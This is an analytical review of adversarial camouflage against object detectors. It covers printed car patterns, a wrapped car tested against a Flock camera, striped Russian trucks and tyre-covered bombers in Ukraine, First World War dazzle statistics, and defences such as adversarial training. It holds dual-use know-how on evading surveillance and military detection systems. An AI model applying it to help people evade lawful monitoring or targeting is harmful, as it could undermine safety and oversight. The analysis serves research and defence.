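The pattern raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 31 percentage points in simulation and by 13 on the real car. Di and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about 60% in the pattern's effect. The same calculation gives 83% for YOLOv8 and 95% for RT-DETR, so their headline figure is for the detector on which the pattern kept the largest share of its effect.

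However, printing and daylight did not cause all of this gap. YOLOv5 missed the plain car in 29% of the simulated tests but only 4% of the real ones, so the car was much easier to detect in the real photographs. Little camouflage is needed to hide a car that a detector can barely recognise. Results for the model car were also mixed, since YOLOv5 found it more often with the pattern than without.

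Di and colleagues attribute RT-DETR's resistance to its transformer design, which they think relies more on global features than on local texture. But in simulation the same detector had the largest increase of the three, so its design alone can't explain the result. They also think that the silhouette and the uncovered wheels, windows and lights helped detectors recognise the real car. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by hiding any of these parts.

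Di and colleagues also took 200 photographs of the patterned car between late afternoon and dusk. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of them, Faster R-CNN in 0.5% and SSD in none. They conclude that dim light hides the pattern's detail and makes detectors rely more on silhouettes, wheels and windows. But they had no evening photographs of a plain car for comparison. Faster R-CNN had missed even the plain car in 13.6% of cases by day, so the evening photographs must have been easier for it for some reason other than the hidden pattern. In Duan and colleagues' simulation, most patterns worked slightly better in the dark.

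Twenty-six photographs taken from a drone produced labels such as "snowboard", "bottle" and "cell phone". Di and colleagues suggest that overhead views are especially vulnerable because the patterned roof fills the picture and the wheels are hidden. They give no miss rates for these photographs and no results for a plain car from above. Detectors trained on everyday photographs have had few examples of cars from overhead, and in Liang and colleagues' simulation YOLOv3 scored only 45% on an ordinary car from a steep angle. The viewpoint may therefore have contributed as much to the odd labels as the pattern did.

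### Where a pattern loses its effect

Di and colleagues attribute the gap to moving the pattern to a different car, enlarging and printing it, changes in light, reflections, image noise, and the detectors' training on large, varied datasets. The Peugeot trial combined all of these factors, so it does not show how much each one contributed.

The first problem is colour, because printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Like Adhikari and colleagues, Du and colleagues penalised unprintable colours, using each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour. Di and colleagues checked their finished design in a similar way. If the design calls for red, green and blue values of (0, 1, 0) and the nearest printable colour is (0.1, 0.8, 0.2), the distance is √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.3. This check does not account for fading ink or for further colour changes made by the camera.

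Di and colleagues chose matte film because glossy film would reflect the sun as bright spots. Shadows are harder to plan for. A shadow across half a door makes one painted colour look like two, with a new edge between them. During design, Du and colleagues made the whole pattern randomly lighter or darker, which imitates a cloudy day but not the shadow of a branch.

The Peugeot trial did not test the effect of dirt. Dust would lower a pattern's contrast, and losing contrast was one of the changes that most weakened Løkken and colleagues' ship patterns. But mud could cover the wheels and other parts that detectors seem to use, so a dirty vehicle would not necessarily be easier to find.

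Curved panels stretch some parts of a pattern and turn others away from the camera. From 60 degrees to the side, a mark 15 centimetres wide appears 7.5 centimetres wide. A fold in cloth can hide the mark completely. If a wall or another vehicle blocks part of the view, the detector receives only part of a pattern that the program designed as a whole, but it also receives less of the vehicle's outline.

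Movement blurs detail in an image. A truck travelling at 10 metres per second moves 10 centimetres during an exposure of one hundredth of a second, enough to merge small neighbouring patches of colour.

Printed film lasts for years, but a detector's operator can replace its software overnight, so even a perfectly reproduced pattern may be used against a detector that its designer never tested. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which patterns designed against YOLOv2 transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. On the Peugeot, the miss rate rose by 13 percentage points with YOLOv5, but by only 6 with YOLOv8 and 3 with YOLO11.

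### How distance removes the pattern before the outline

A camera's resolution can be expressed as the angle that each pixel covers. Suppose this angle is 0.2 milliradians, or 0.0002 radians. For such small angles, the width that one pixel covers is simply the distance multiplied by the angle:

width per pixel = distance × 0.0002

At 100 metres a pixel covers 2 centimetres, so a pattern element 15 centimetres wide spans 7.5 pixels. At 1,000 metres a pixel covers 20 centimetres, and the same element spans 0.75 of a pixel. The last column shows the side of our truck, which is 8 metres long and 3 metres high.

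| Distance | Width per pixel | 15 cm element | Side of the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2 cm | 7.5 pixels | 400 × 150 pixels |
| 250 m | 5 cm | 3 pixels | 160 × 60 pixels |
| 500 m | 10 cm | 1.5 pixels | 80 × 30 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 20 cm | 0.75 pixels | 40 × 15 pixels |

A camera needs at least two pixels for each pair of light and dark stripes to record the pattern. At 1,000 metres, a pair of 15-centimetre stripes covers only 1.5 pixels, so the stripes blur towards their average colour or produce a false, coarser pattern. The truck is still 40 pixels long, enough to show a rough outline and perhaps the gap behind the cab. Beyond a certain distance, the detector therefore has to rely mainly on shape and overall colour.

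Real limits are usually stricter because lenses and shimmering air blur the image, and many detectors shrink the photograph before processing it. If the software reduces the picture to a quarter of its width, the element at 100 metres drops from 7.5 pixels to about 1.9. A longer lens increases the number of pixels across the element because each pixel then covers a smaller angle.

The designer could use larger patches, but each would have to be 1.5 metres wide to span 7.5 pixels at 1,000 metres. Only about five would fit along the truck, leaving a program far fewer arrangements to choose from. Du and colleagues worked at 40 and 60 metres, while the military vehicles in van Lier and colleagues' videos were 1 to 4.5 kilometres away.

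### Missed frames and tracking

A surveillance camera usually records many frames of a passing vehicle. Tracking software links the detections across frames, estimates the vehicle's speed and direction, and predicts where it should appear next. If the detector misses the vehicle in one frame, the software can keep the track open and resume it when the next detection appears near the predicted position.

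Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and a pattern hides a truck in 80% of them. The attack success rate, as Yan and colleagues measure it, is 80%, but the detector still finds the truck about twice a second. If the tracker drops a track after two seconds without a detection, it loses the truck only after 20 misses in a row. If the frames are independent, the chance that the next 20 are all misses is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

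Neighbouring video frames look almost the same, so a pattern that works from one side may hide the truck for several seconds and then fail as the truck turns. The order of the misses therefore matters as much as their number, but a single success rate does not show the order. A pattern could also prevent a track from starting, or make the label change so often that the software discards the detections. Yan and colleagues filmed continuous video but scored each frame separately, so their result does not show whether a tracker would have lost the wearer.

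### The wrapped car at Def Con

In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen presented a car wrapped in a camouflage pattern at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to Bitdefender, a security company, he drove the car, a 2009 Toyota Yaris, past a working camera made by Flock, which supplies American police forces with cameras that read number plates and record vehicles. The camera recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen said this proved the pattern worked, although the wheels had been difficult. His program had found the pattern by trial and error, after 31 million attempts.

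Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports his claim that the patterns defeated 11 open-source surveillance models, and concludes that they can fool other companies' products too. That conclusion does not follow, because a pattern that works on public models may fail on a private one. The Czech news report *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, from Centrum.cz, says the project concedes that no single pattern beats all 11. It also describes the public evidence at that point as one test on one camera, without an independent audit, raw logs or a complete video.

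The wrap was less effective in a later video. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the car channel Donut Media tested the Yaris with and without it. The camera's software identified the plain car as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car with the body wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

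The final step both enlarged the pattern and hid the windows, so a plain film over the same areas might have had the same effect. Carscoops does not report the number of runs, so the failure to trigger could also have been an occasional miss.

No controlled test of the wrap appears to have been published by early October 2026. Such a test would need to compare repeated passes, at the same speed and in the same light, with the car bare, in plain film, in film with a random pattern and in film with the computed pattern. The windows would need to be covered in the same way for all three films.

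## Reports from the battlefield

The wrapped Yaris drove past the same camera with and without its film, but no comparable test is public for the camouflage that soldiers have tried in the war in Ukraine. The public evidence is mostly photographs, claims from the two armies and the opinions of outside experts.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks in high-contrast paint began to appear on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ trucks with two kinds of pattern, roughly straight zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. The white paint may lie over black, the standard dark green, or both. The patterns cover most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres, which most of the computed patterns in simulation left bare.

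Russian military bloggers said the zebra paint on Russian trucks was meant to confuse the guidance systems of Ukrainian drones, and one blogger named the Hornet, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report. The Hornet is a US-made attack drone that Ukraine has used since the spring against supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that an operator picks a target, which software may have flagged, and the drone then dives at it without further steering from the operator. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of a report in *The Telegraph*, adds that the Hornet's developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment.

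Paint could therefore matter both when the software searches for targets and when the drone follows one. During the search, an operator watching several drones may never look at a truck that the software doesn't flag. Newdick presumes that the paint is meant for this phase. Once an operator has chosen the truck, the drone only has to keep following it, and bold stripes might even make that easier.

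Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. Forest green and the "Z" that marks Russian vehicles would be obvious cues. If the training images contain no dazzle patterns, he expects the detector to perform worse. He also said that developers deliberately keep military models narrow, so that a model trained on military buses does not pick out school buses. Such a model might handle unusual paint less well than the general-purpose detectors in most published tests.

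Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, gave much the same explanation. He thinks the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution" and may work better than many people realise, but not for long. Ukraine would have to retrain its software on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern.

Both men describe unfamiliar paint, and no report suggests that a program designed the stripes to defeat a detector. The closest published evidence therefore comes from simulated tests of control patterns, which had mixed results. A random pattern made the car in Suryanto and colleagues' study noticeably harder to detect, but random pixels had little effect on the military truck in Dimitriu and colleagues' study. Broad stripes differ from both patterns. They stay visible at longer range than pixel-sized noise and add long false edges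 that could disturb a detector that relies on local shape.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the stripes help much. They are far more conspicuous to people than green paint. Newdick points out that Ukraine could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, warns that a drone trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. She also told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on a thermal camera. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, was less certain, because the paint might itself reduce the truck's heat signature. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes doubted that they would have any effect on modern drones.

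Ukrainian officials have given no figures. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that Russia was constantly testing new camouflage and Ukraine was constantly adapting to it, but declined to give specifics. He also said that a human always authorises a strike. In July a Brave1 spokesperson claimed that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia, according to an *Economist* article that Infobae carried in Spanish. Major Mykola Kolesnyk said on 3 June that the paint would not prevent strikes "in any way", but as the commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment he would have reason to say so whether or not it was true. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports his statement but gives no count of striped trucks attacked, hit or missed.

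No measurements of the stripes' effect appear to be public as of early October 2026. The evidence is what the bloggers say the paint is for and what experts think it might do.

Similar paint has since appeared elsewhere. The *Economist* article mentions dazzle patterns on Russian drones, presumably meant to confuse Ukrainian interceptors. UNIAN's *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж (фото)* describes a photograph of a Russian cargo ship, the *Mechta S*, painted in geometric shapes.

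OBOZ.UA's *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет* reports that Russian forces in occupied territory have begun painting military trucks orange instead of blue. Petro Andriushchenko, the Ukrainian observer who reported the change, said he did not know whether it was a seasonal trend, a shortage of blue paint or an attempt to confuse drones. Orange and blue are common colours for roadworks vehicles and tankers. If the aim is to pass for civilian traffic, orange paint could fool human operators as well as machines, whereas stripes attract operators' attention.

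### Tyres on parked bombers

From about August 2023, satellite images showed rows of old tyres on the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base. The tyres later appeared on other aircraft, including a Su-34 fighter-bomber.

Some observers thought the tyres on Russian aircraft might absorb part of the blast from a small drone. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that they were meant to confuse missiles whose seekers compare a picture of the target with stored images. Around that time, Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles and was reportedly using a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile, all with infrared imaging seekers. The timing fits protection against drones equally well, since Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked the Engels-2 air base.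 The tyres may also have been meant for both purposes.

If tyres on an aircraft protect it physically, drones should still hit it but do less damage, whereas if they confuse a missile's seeker, more missiles should miss. An undamaged bomber on its own supports neither explanation, because Ukraine may not have fired at it.

On 13 September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, brought up tyres at a public CSIS discussion, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). She called them a "classic unclassified example" and said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone treated this as official confirmation of its theory, but Moore did not say why Russia had put the tyres there. In the remarks it quotes, she also did not name any models or say how often they failed. Her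 statement is still better evidence than the expert comments on stripes, because she worked on targeting software in a senior post and may have known of tests.

Moore's main point was that soldiers should be able to label new images themselves and retrain a model as soon as the enemy changed something. If that took six months, she said, the enemy could respond the next day by putting something else on top of the aircraft.

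The tyres barely change the aircraft's contour, but a seeker has to find that contour from the contrast between the wing and the concrete. Dark tyres near the edge of a pale wing create a second edge beside the real one. Where the tyres match the ground, the wing can look narrower or broken into pieces. In an infrared image, the effect could change during the day if rubber and metal warm and cool at different rates. Moore mentioned two possible remedies, looking for a different plane shape and allowing for a change of colour on the wings.

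The type of seeker also matters. A missile that matches edges against a stored image, as the contour-matching systems of the 1990s did, is designed to depend on outline. If tyres defeated such a missile, that would be little evidence of which cues a neural network had learned.

### Painted outlines and other decoys

Russia has also painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, close to real bombers covered in tyres. At one naval base, a painted submarine silhouette had a mock sail (the tower on top of the hull). The War Zone thinks the silhouettes were probably meant to lure missiles with imaging seekers away from real targets.

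A painting of an aircraft presents the outline without the object, much like the silhouettes in Baker and colleagues' tests. Neither The War Zone nor RFE/RL reports a missile hitting one of the paintings. If missiles regularly struck them, that would show that a flat outline was enough for the missiles' seekers, but not that the seekers needed an outline to find a real aircraft.

A painting has no height, so it casts no shadow, and in infrared it may soon reach the same temperature as the concrete around it. The mock sail at least gives the submarine a shadow. If the seeker selects the best match in view, the silhouettes might not need to be very convincing, because the tyres may make the real bombers a worse match. The War Zone also quotes General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, as saying that decoys have to imitate an aircraft's signature and the activity around it,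 and that an inflatable F-35 would no longer fool anyone.

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (October 2026), Édouard Maurin is unusually open about how little anyone has observed. Maurin fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and later founded a company that makes decoys. He describes a fake radio call in January 2025 that drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker within two minutes, revealing that they held a trench.

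He proposes using deception against automated sensing and classification as well as against commanders. But he writes that the effect on automated classifiers "is my proposal, not an observed result"; he observed a human reaction. He hypothesises that a decoy will either create a false picture or use up analysts' attention before they reject it. He also concedes that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a decoy signature it has already learned. His article covers decoys and false signals, so it is not evidence about paint, but his caveat applies equally to the trucks and the bombers.

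### Marines under a cardboard box

In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a story he heard from Phil Root, an official at the US research agency DARPA. Engineers spent several days training a system to detect people while a group of Marines walked around in front of it. The Marines then had to approach and touch the device without being detected. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two crept forward under a cardboard box, and one dressed in fir branches. According to Root, the system detected none of the eight Marines who tried.

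The system had probably learned what walking people look like and had never seen anyone somersault. The somersaults are the most interesting case for the question of outline, because the Marines' clothing stayed in view while their posture and movement changed. This resembles Alcorn and colleagues' test, in which a classifier failed on familiar vehicles in unfamiliar poses. The box is less informative because it hid most of the body, leaving little of a person to detect by shape or surface.

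Scharre's account is an anecdote about one model trained on a few days of data. It includes no confidence scores and no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally that day. A model trained on more varied footage, or one that flagged any moving object, might have detected all eight Marines. Human guards would probably have noticed a box moving towards them.

### The wartime record of dazzle

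Commentators on the striped trucks often cite First World War dazzle as a precedent, although it was meant to make submarine commanders misjudge a ship's course and speed. Dazzle is more useful as an example of how hard it is to learn from combat records.

Fast Company (2026) gives these figures, second-hand, from a British Admiralty analysis of 1918:

| Measure | Dazzle-painted ships | Unpainted ships |
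|---|---|---|
| Sailings on which the ship was attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Torpedoed ships hit amidships | 41% | 52% |

The first row suggests that dazzle attracted attacks, and the other two suggest that it spoiled the submarines' aim. Its overall effect depends on the share of attacks in which a torpedo hit, which is missing. If that share was the same for both groups, the risk of sinking on a given sailing was proportional to 1.47 × 0.43, or 0.63, for dazzled ships and 1.12 × 0.54, or 0.60, for the others, so the two differences would almost cancel out. If dazzle made more torpedoes miss, which was its purpose, dazzled ships could have been considerably safer.

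Even a complete set of figures would not show whether the paint affected attacks, because nobody assigned it at random. Suppose submarines attacked large ships on 2% of sailings and small ships on 0.9%, whatever their paint. If half of the dazzled ships were large but only a fifth of the unpainted ones were, the attack rates would be 1.45% for dazzled ships and 1.12% for unpainted ones. The inputs are invented, but the resulting rates are very close to the real ones, even though the paint has no effect in this example.

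Size could distort the other two rows as well. A large ship may survive a torpedo that would sink a small one. It is also longer, so a torpedo that would pass ahead of a small ship can still hit a large one near the bow. That would lower the share of hits amidships even if the paint had no effect.

The route matters because submarines were more common in some waters than others. Convoys matter because escorts could force a submarine to fire hastily or from farther away, which would also spoil its aim. A fair comparison would match painted and unpainted ships of similar size that sailed the same route in the same month with the same protection.

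Fast Company finds a "cleaner signal" in American figures compiled by the analyst Harold Van Buskirk. Between March and November 1918, 78 unpainted American merchant ships of more than 2,500 tons were sunk, compared with 18 painted ones. Painted ships made up 19% of these losses, but Fast Company doesn't give their share of sailings. If that share was also 19%, the paint made no difference. If it was half, the paint may have helped a great deal.

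Experiments avoid most of these problems. In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked observers looking through a periscope to judge the direction of painted model ships. Timothy Meese and Samantha Strong of Aston University reanalysed his results in 2025 and found that his experiment lacked an adequate control. They supplied one by showing people pictures of his ships with and without the dazzle paint.

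The main finding was a "horizon effect", a tendency to see a ship as sailing along the horizon even when its true course differs by as much as 25 degrees. This happened even without dazzle, and the paint added a smaller effect of its own. Fast Company wrongly attributes the horizon effect to dazzle's intersecting lines. Without the unpainted control, researchers would have credited the paint with most of an illusion that affects any ship.

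### The comparisons missing from Ukraine

The evidence on the trucks has the same problem as the evidence on Van Buskirk's ships. Suppose 5 of the 100 trucks in a set of strike videos have stripes. If 10% of the trucks on those roads are striped, a striped truck has a little under half the risk of a plain one. If only 2% are striped, it has more than two and a half times the risk. The videos would look the same in both cases, because they mostly show trucks that drones found, and there is little public record of the trucks that got through.

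Comparing truck losses before and after the paint appeared does not show whether it worked, because too much else was changing. According to Vesti.bg, strikes in the zone 30 to 180 kilometres behind the front had quadrupled between February and May. Total truck losses could therefore have kept rising in June even if the stripes had protected every truck painted with them.

Russia was also trying other forms of protection. Nezavisen Vesnik's *(Видео) Руски командири наредиле 50 возила во колона во Донецк* (2026) reports that Russian forces were fitting metal cages to some trucks, using side roads and guarding important convoys with machine guns. UNITED24 Media describes orders to move more fuel in civilian vehicles. If units that striped their trucks also fitted cages, either the stripes or the cages could explain a lower loss rate.

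A single attack can also distort the totals. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in all of May, according to Vesti.bg. In early July, Ukrainian drones hit more than 50 vehicles in one convoy, Nezavisen Vesnik reports. If all or none of those vehicles had been striped, that attack alone could have decided the month's comparison between striped and unstriped vehicles.

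Strikes also need to be sorted by whether a person or software found the target. Most combat drones still have a human operator, according to the *Economist* article, and a strike on a striped truck that a person spotted by eye provides no information about the software. The useful cases are those in which the software searched first, but videos of the final dive rarely show whether it did. The sensor matters too, because a hit guided by a thermal camera is not a fair test of visible paint. Fast Company claims that software using radar images identified camouflaged Russian warships at Novorossiysk with over 90% accuracy, but gives no figure for unpainted ships.

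Secrecy makes all of this harder to find out. Russia knows which of its trucks came back, but not whether a drone saw one and failed to recognise it. Ukraine has the recordings, so its engineers could run the same detector on footage of striped and plain trucks, filmed on the same roads at similar heights and times of day, and compare the scores. That would be a much better test than counting burnt vehicles, but publishing the result would show Russia which patterns to keep.

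## Experiments on making recognisers harder to fool

Engineers with recordings of striped trucks could compare detection scores and also change how the detector learns, so that new paint patterns affect it less. Researchers have tried making networks rely on shape, training them on attacks, and adding other sensors.

### Would a recogniser that relies on shape ignore paint?

The argument for relying on shape is that paint changes a truck's surface but not its outline, so a model that identified trucks by outline should give the same answer before and after painting.

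A recognition model has to infer an object's outline from differences in brightness and colour between pixels, and paint can alter those differences. In Burgert and colleagues' control experiment, false lines alone reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by nearly half. A program that generates camouflage patterns can place such lines where they reduce accuracy most.

A model may also rely on local shapes, such as wheels and windscreen corners, instead of the overall outline. It can still do well on many shape tests, but a pattern can imitate or interrupt these features without changing the outline. In Baker and colleagues' tests, VGG-19 failed on all six silhouettes once they had small teeth cut into their edges, although the overall forms were intact.

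Changing an object's silhouette could fool even a model that recovered it correctly. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues deformed cars without changing their colours and achieved an effective attack success rate of 79% in the more realistic renderer. Wang and colleagues computed bare outlines that networks gave almost any chosen label, so a program can search for misleading outlines as well as misleading paint. Relying on shape would still help the defender, because changing an outline takes nets or panels, which are bulkier than paint.

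### Older evidence on shape bias and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues had found that training on stylised pictures raised both shape bias and robustness to image distortions, which suggested that shape bias caused the robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained small ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet categories. For some, they used edge maps, which are line drawings that another network had extracted from the photographs and that keep an object's shape but not its texture. For others, they used photographs or edge maps restyled to look like paintings, or an equal blend of stylised edge maps and ordinary photographs.

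All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs and recognised about 87% of new ones. The researchers tested the networks on 100 cue-conflict images and on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost. The shape-bias values in the table below are calculated from their counts using the usual formula.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
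|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary one, but did slightly worse on corrupted photographs. The network trained on blended images gave far fewer shape answers and was the most robust. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness came from the variety of styles in training and that shape bias was mostly a by-product. They measured shape bias by the number of shape answers, which ranks edge maps above stylised photographs. The ratio reverses that order, but their conclusion holds with either measure.

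*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. More shape-biased versions tended to do worse on ordinary photographs. Among versions without adversarial training, shape bias was moderately linked to recognising sketches, cartoons and similar renditions, but not significantly to resisting corruption or attack. Among the adversarially trained versions, those with a roughly equal reliance on shape and texture resisted attacks best. However, these versions had nearly identical training settings, so they are weak evidence of a general rule.

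Both studies used an earlier generation of classifiers, and Gavrikov and Keuper relied on the shape-bias ratio that Kim and colleagues later criticised. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) reports a strong correlation between robustness and measures based on images reduced to particular cues. But accuracy on images with most of their information removed is itself a kind of robustness, so some correlation would be expected.

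### Training on an infant's view

A newborn sees a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated how human sight improves from there. They collected measurements of eyesight from birth to the age of 25 and used them to alter each training picture to match a simulated age. In their "balanced" version, each pass through the training pictures represented two months of development.

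The program blurred pictures less as the simulated age rose, and mixed in more colour. Contrast needed a further step. Any picture can be broken down into overlapping waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail, and the program deleted every wave weaker than a threshold T:

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the strength of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is the age in months. The researchers chose β and λ, which set the starting threshold and how quickly it falls. One value they tried for β was 0.0001. With that value and C at 0, the program deletes every wave weaker than a ten-thousandth of the strongest. When C reaches 1, it deletes nothing.

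After training on 1.5 million pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The balanced version had a shape bias of 83% and was 4.3 points less accurate. A version with a faster schedule had a shape bias of 70% and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, while the version most strongly tuned for shape reached 90%. Contrast had the largest effect, and in a separate comparison, contrast development alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone.

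Lu and colleagues also used pictures in which parts of a scene, such as buildings or clouds, form a hidden shape. The version tuned for shape found the hidden shape 36% of the time, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on stylised pictures. Despite its high shape bias, the stylised network had evidently not learned to combine distant parts of a picture.

The balanced version was also more accurate on damaged pictures. When the damage was severe, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under faults such as heavy compression. This could help at long range, where a truck is blurred. Some of the benefit may come from training on degraded pictures, as Mummadi and colleagues' results suggest, but that can't easily explain the better results under noise and weather, which the infant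 schedule didn't include.

The attacks test immunity more directly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes a picture's pixels in small steps, following the gradient towards a wrong answer while keeping every change within a limit. The strongest setting tested had a limit of 0.001, about a thousandth of the brightness range. Van Lier and colleagues' pattern for military vehicles could change each pixel 31 times as much. At that setting of 0.001, accuracy was 39% for the balanced version and 11% for the ordinary network. Even with a shape bias above 80%, the balanced version still misclassified 61% of the pictures after changes nobody would see, though it would have got some of them wrong anyway.

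The researchers also compared the infant schedule with adversarial training, which took 4.6 times as much computing time. Adversarially trained networks did well against computed attacks like those in their training, but the balanced version did better against random noise, which the paper calls a black-box attack. The comparison therefore doesn't show which network would better resist a pattern computed to fool another model.

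Lu and colleagues tested classifiers on digital pictures. They did not test detectors, adversarial patches or painted objects, so they did not directly measure resistance to physical camouflage. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, a separate project that trains networks on videos with a similar progression, includes tests on silhouettes, which are more relevant to how far models depend on outline.

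### Retraining and adversarial training

The simplest defence is to photograph or simulate vehicles in the new paint, label the images correctly and add them to the training set. But the model may learn that pattern and little else. Alcorn and colleagues' retrained classifier, for example, handled difficult poses of the objects in its training images but still failed on most poses of other objects of the same classes.

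Adversarial training computes new attacks throughout the training process:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

θ stands for the numbers inside the model f, x is a picture and y is the correct answer. L measures the model's error, δ is a change to the picture within a set limit, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner step looks for the change that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the model to give the right answer despite that change. The attack has to change as the model does.

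Most early work of this kind used faint changes spread over the whole picture, unlike printed camouflage. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), short for patch-based composite adversarial training, combines such changes with patches. It gives each object in a training picture a 50% chance of receiving a square patch. It divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the 32 where a change of colour would most affect the detector's error. It also adds a faint computed change, at most 4/255 of the brightness range, across the whole picture.

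The position of the patch is random. If the patch were always in the same place on an object, the detector could use it to locate the object instead of learning to resist the patch. A detector retrained on one military paint scheme could similarly learn to identify trucks by that paint.

The researchers trained the detector Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs from COCO and tested it on detecting people. AdvPatch is a printed-style patch, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a person's clothing. For each defence, the researchers redesigned the attacks with full access to the defended model. The figures are average precision in per cent.

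| Training or defence | Photographs, no attack | AdvPatch | Simulated people, no attack | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi, which finds and removes patches | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training, faint changes only (AdvOD) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

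PBCAT lowered average precision on the ordinary photographs by less than one point. The two clothing patterns were unlike anything in its training, and the detector kept only about 60 to 65% of its score against them. The ten defences that did not use adversarial training, most of which filtered pictures or the network's internal signals, all scored 6% or less against both patterns.

Training on patches alone gave no real improvement over ordinary training, scoring 35.4% against AdvPatch and below 2% against both clothing patterns. Larger patches did not help either. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's width lowered the score against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch destroys too much information about the object for the detector to learn from. The faint change covers everything but leaves the object recognisable.

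PBCAT's protection varied with both the detector and the pattern, so a result for one combination is a poor guide to another. Against AdvTexture, PBCAT raised FCOS from 0% to 55.1% but the transformer-based DN-DETR only from 0.3% to 16.8%. Against AdvCaT, DN-DETR did better, at 56.8% compared with 26.0% for FCOS.

The attacks have also improved. In Yan and colleagues' simulated comparison, AdvTexture succeeded against an ordinary Faster R-CNN 12% of the time, compared with 93% for their own 2026 pattern. PBCAT's published tests do not include that newer pattern.

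For a physical test, Li and colleagues used four videos of people in patterned clothing. They report that the PBCAT detector found the wearers in most frames, while the ordinary detector often missed them, but they give no percentages. They argue that digital tests are enough because printed attacks are usually weaker than digital ones. That is reasonable for a pattern that loses colour and detail in printing, but it doesn't show whether the results carry over from people to vehicles or from everyday photographs to overhead images.

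They did not measure which cues the retrained detector used, so its improvement is not evidence that it relied more on outline. In Kim and colleagues' newer test, adversarial training did not increase classifiers' sensitivity to shape.

### Adding sensors, motion and viewpoints

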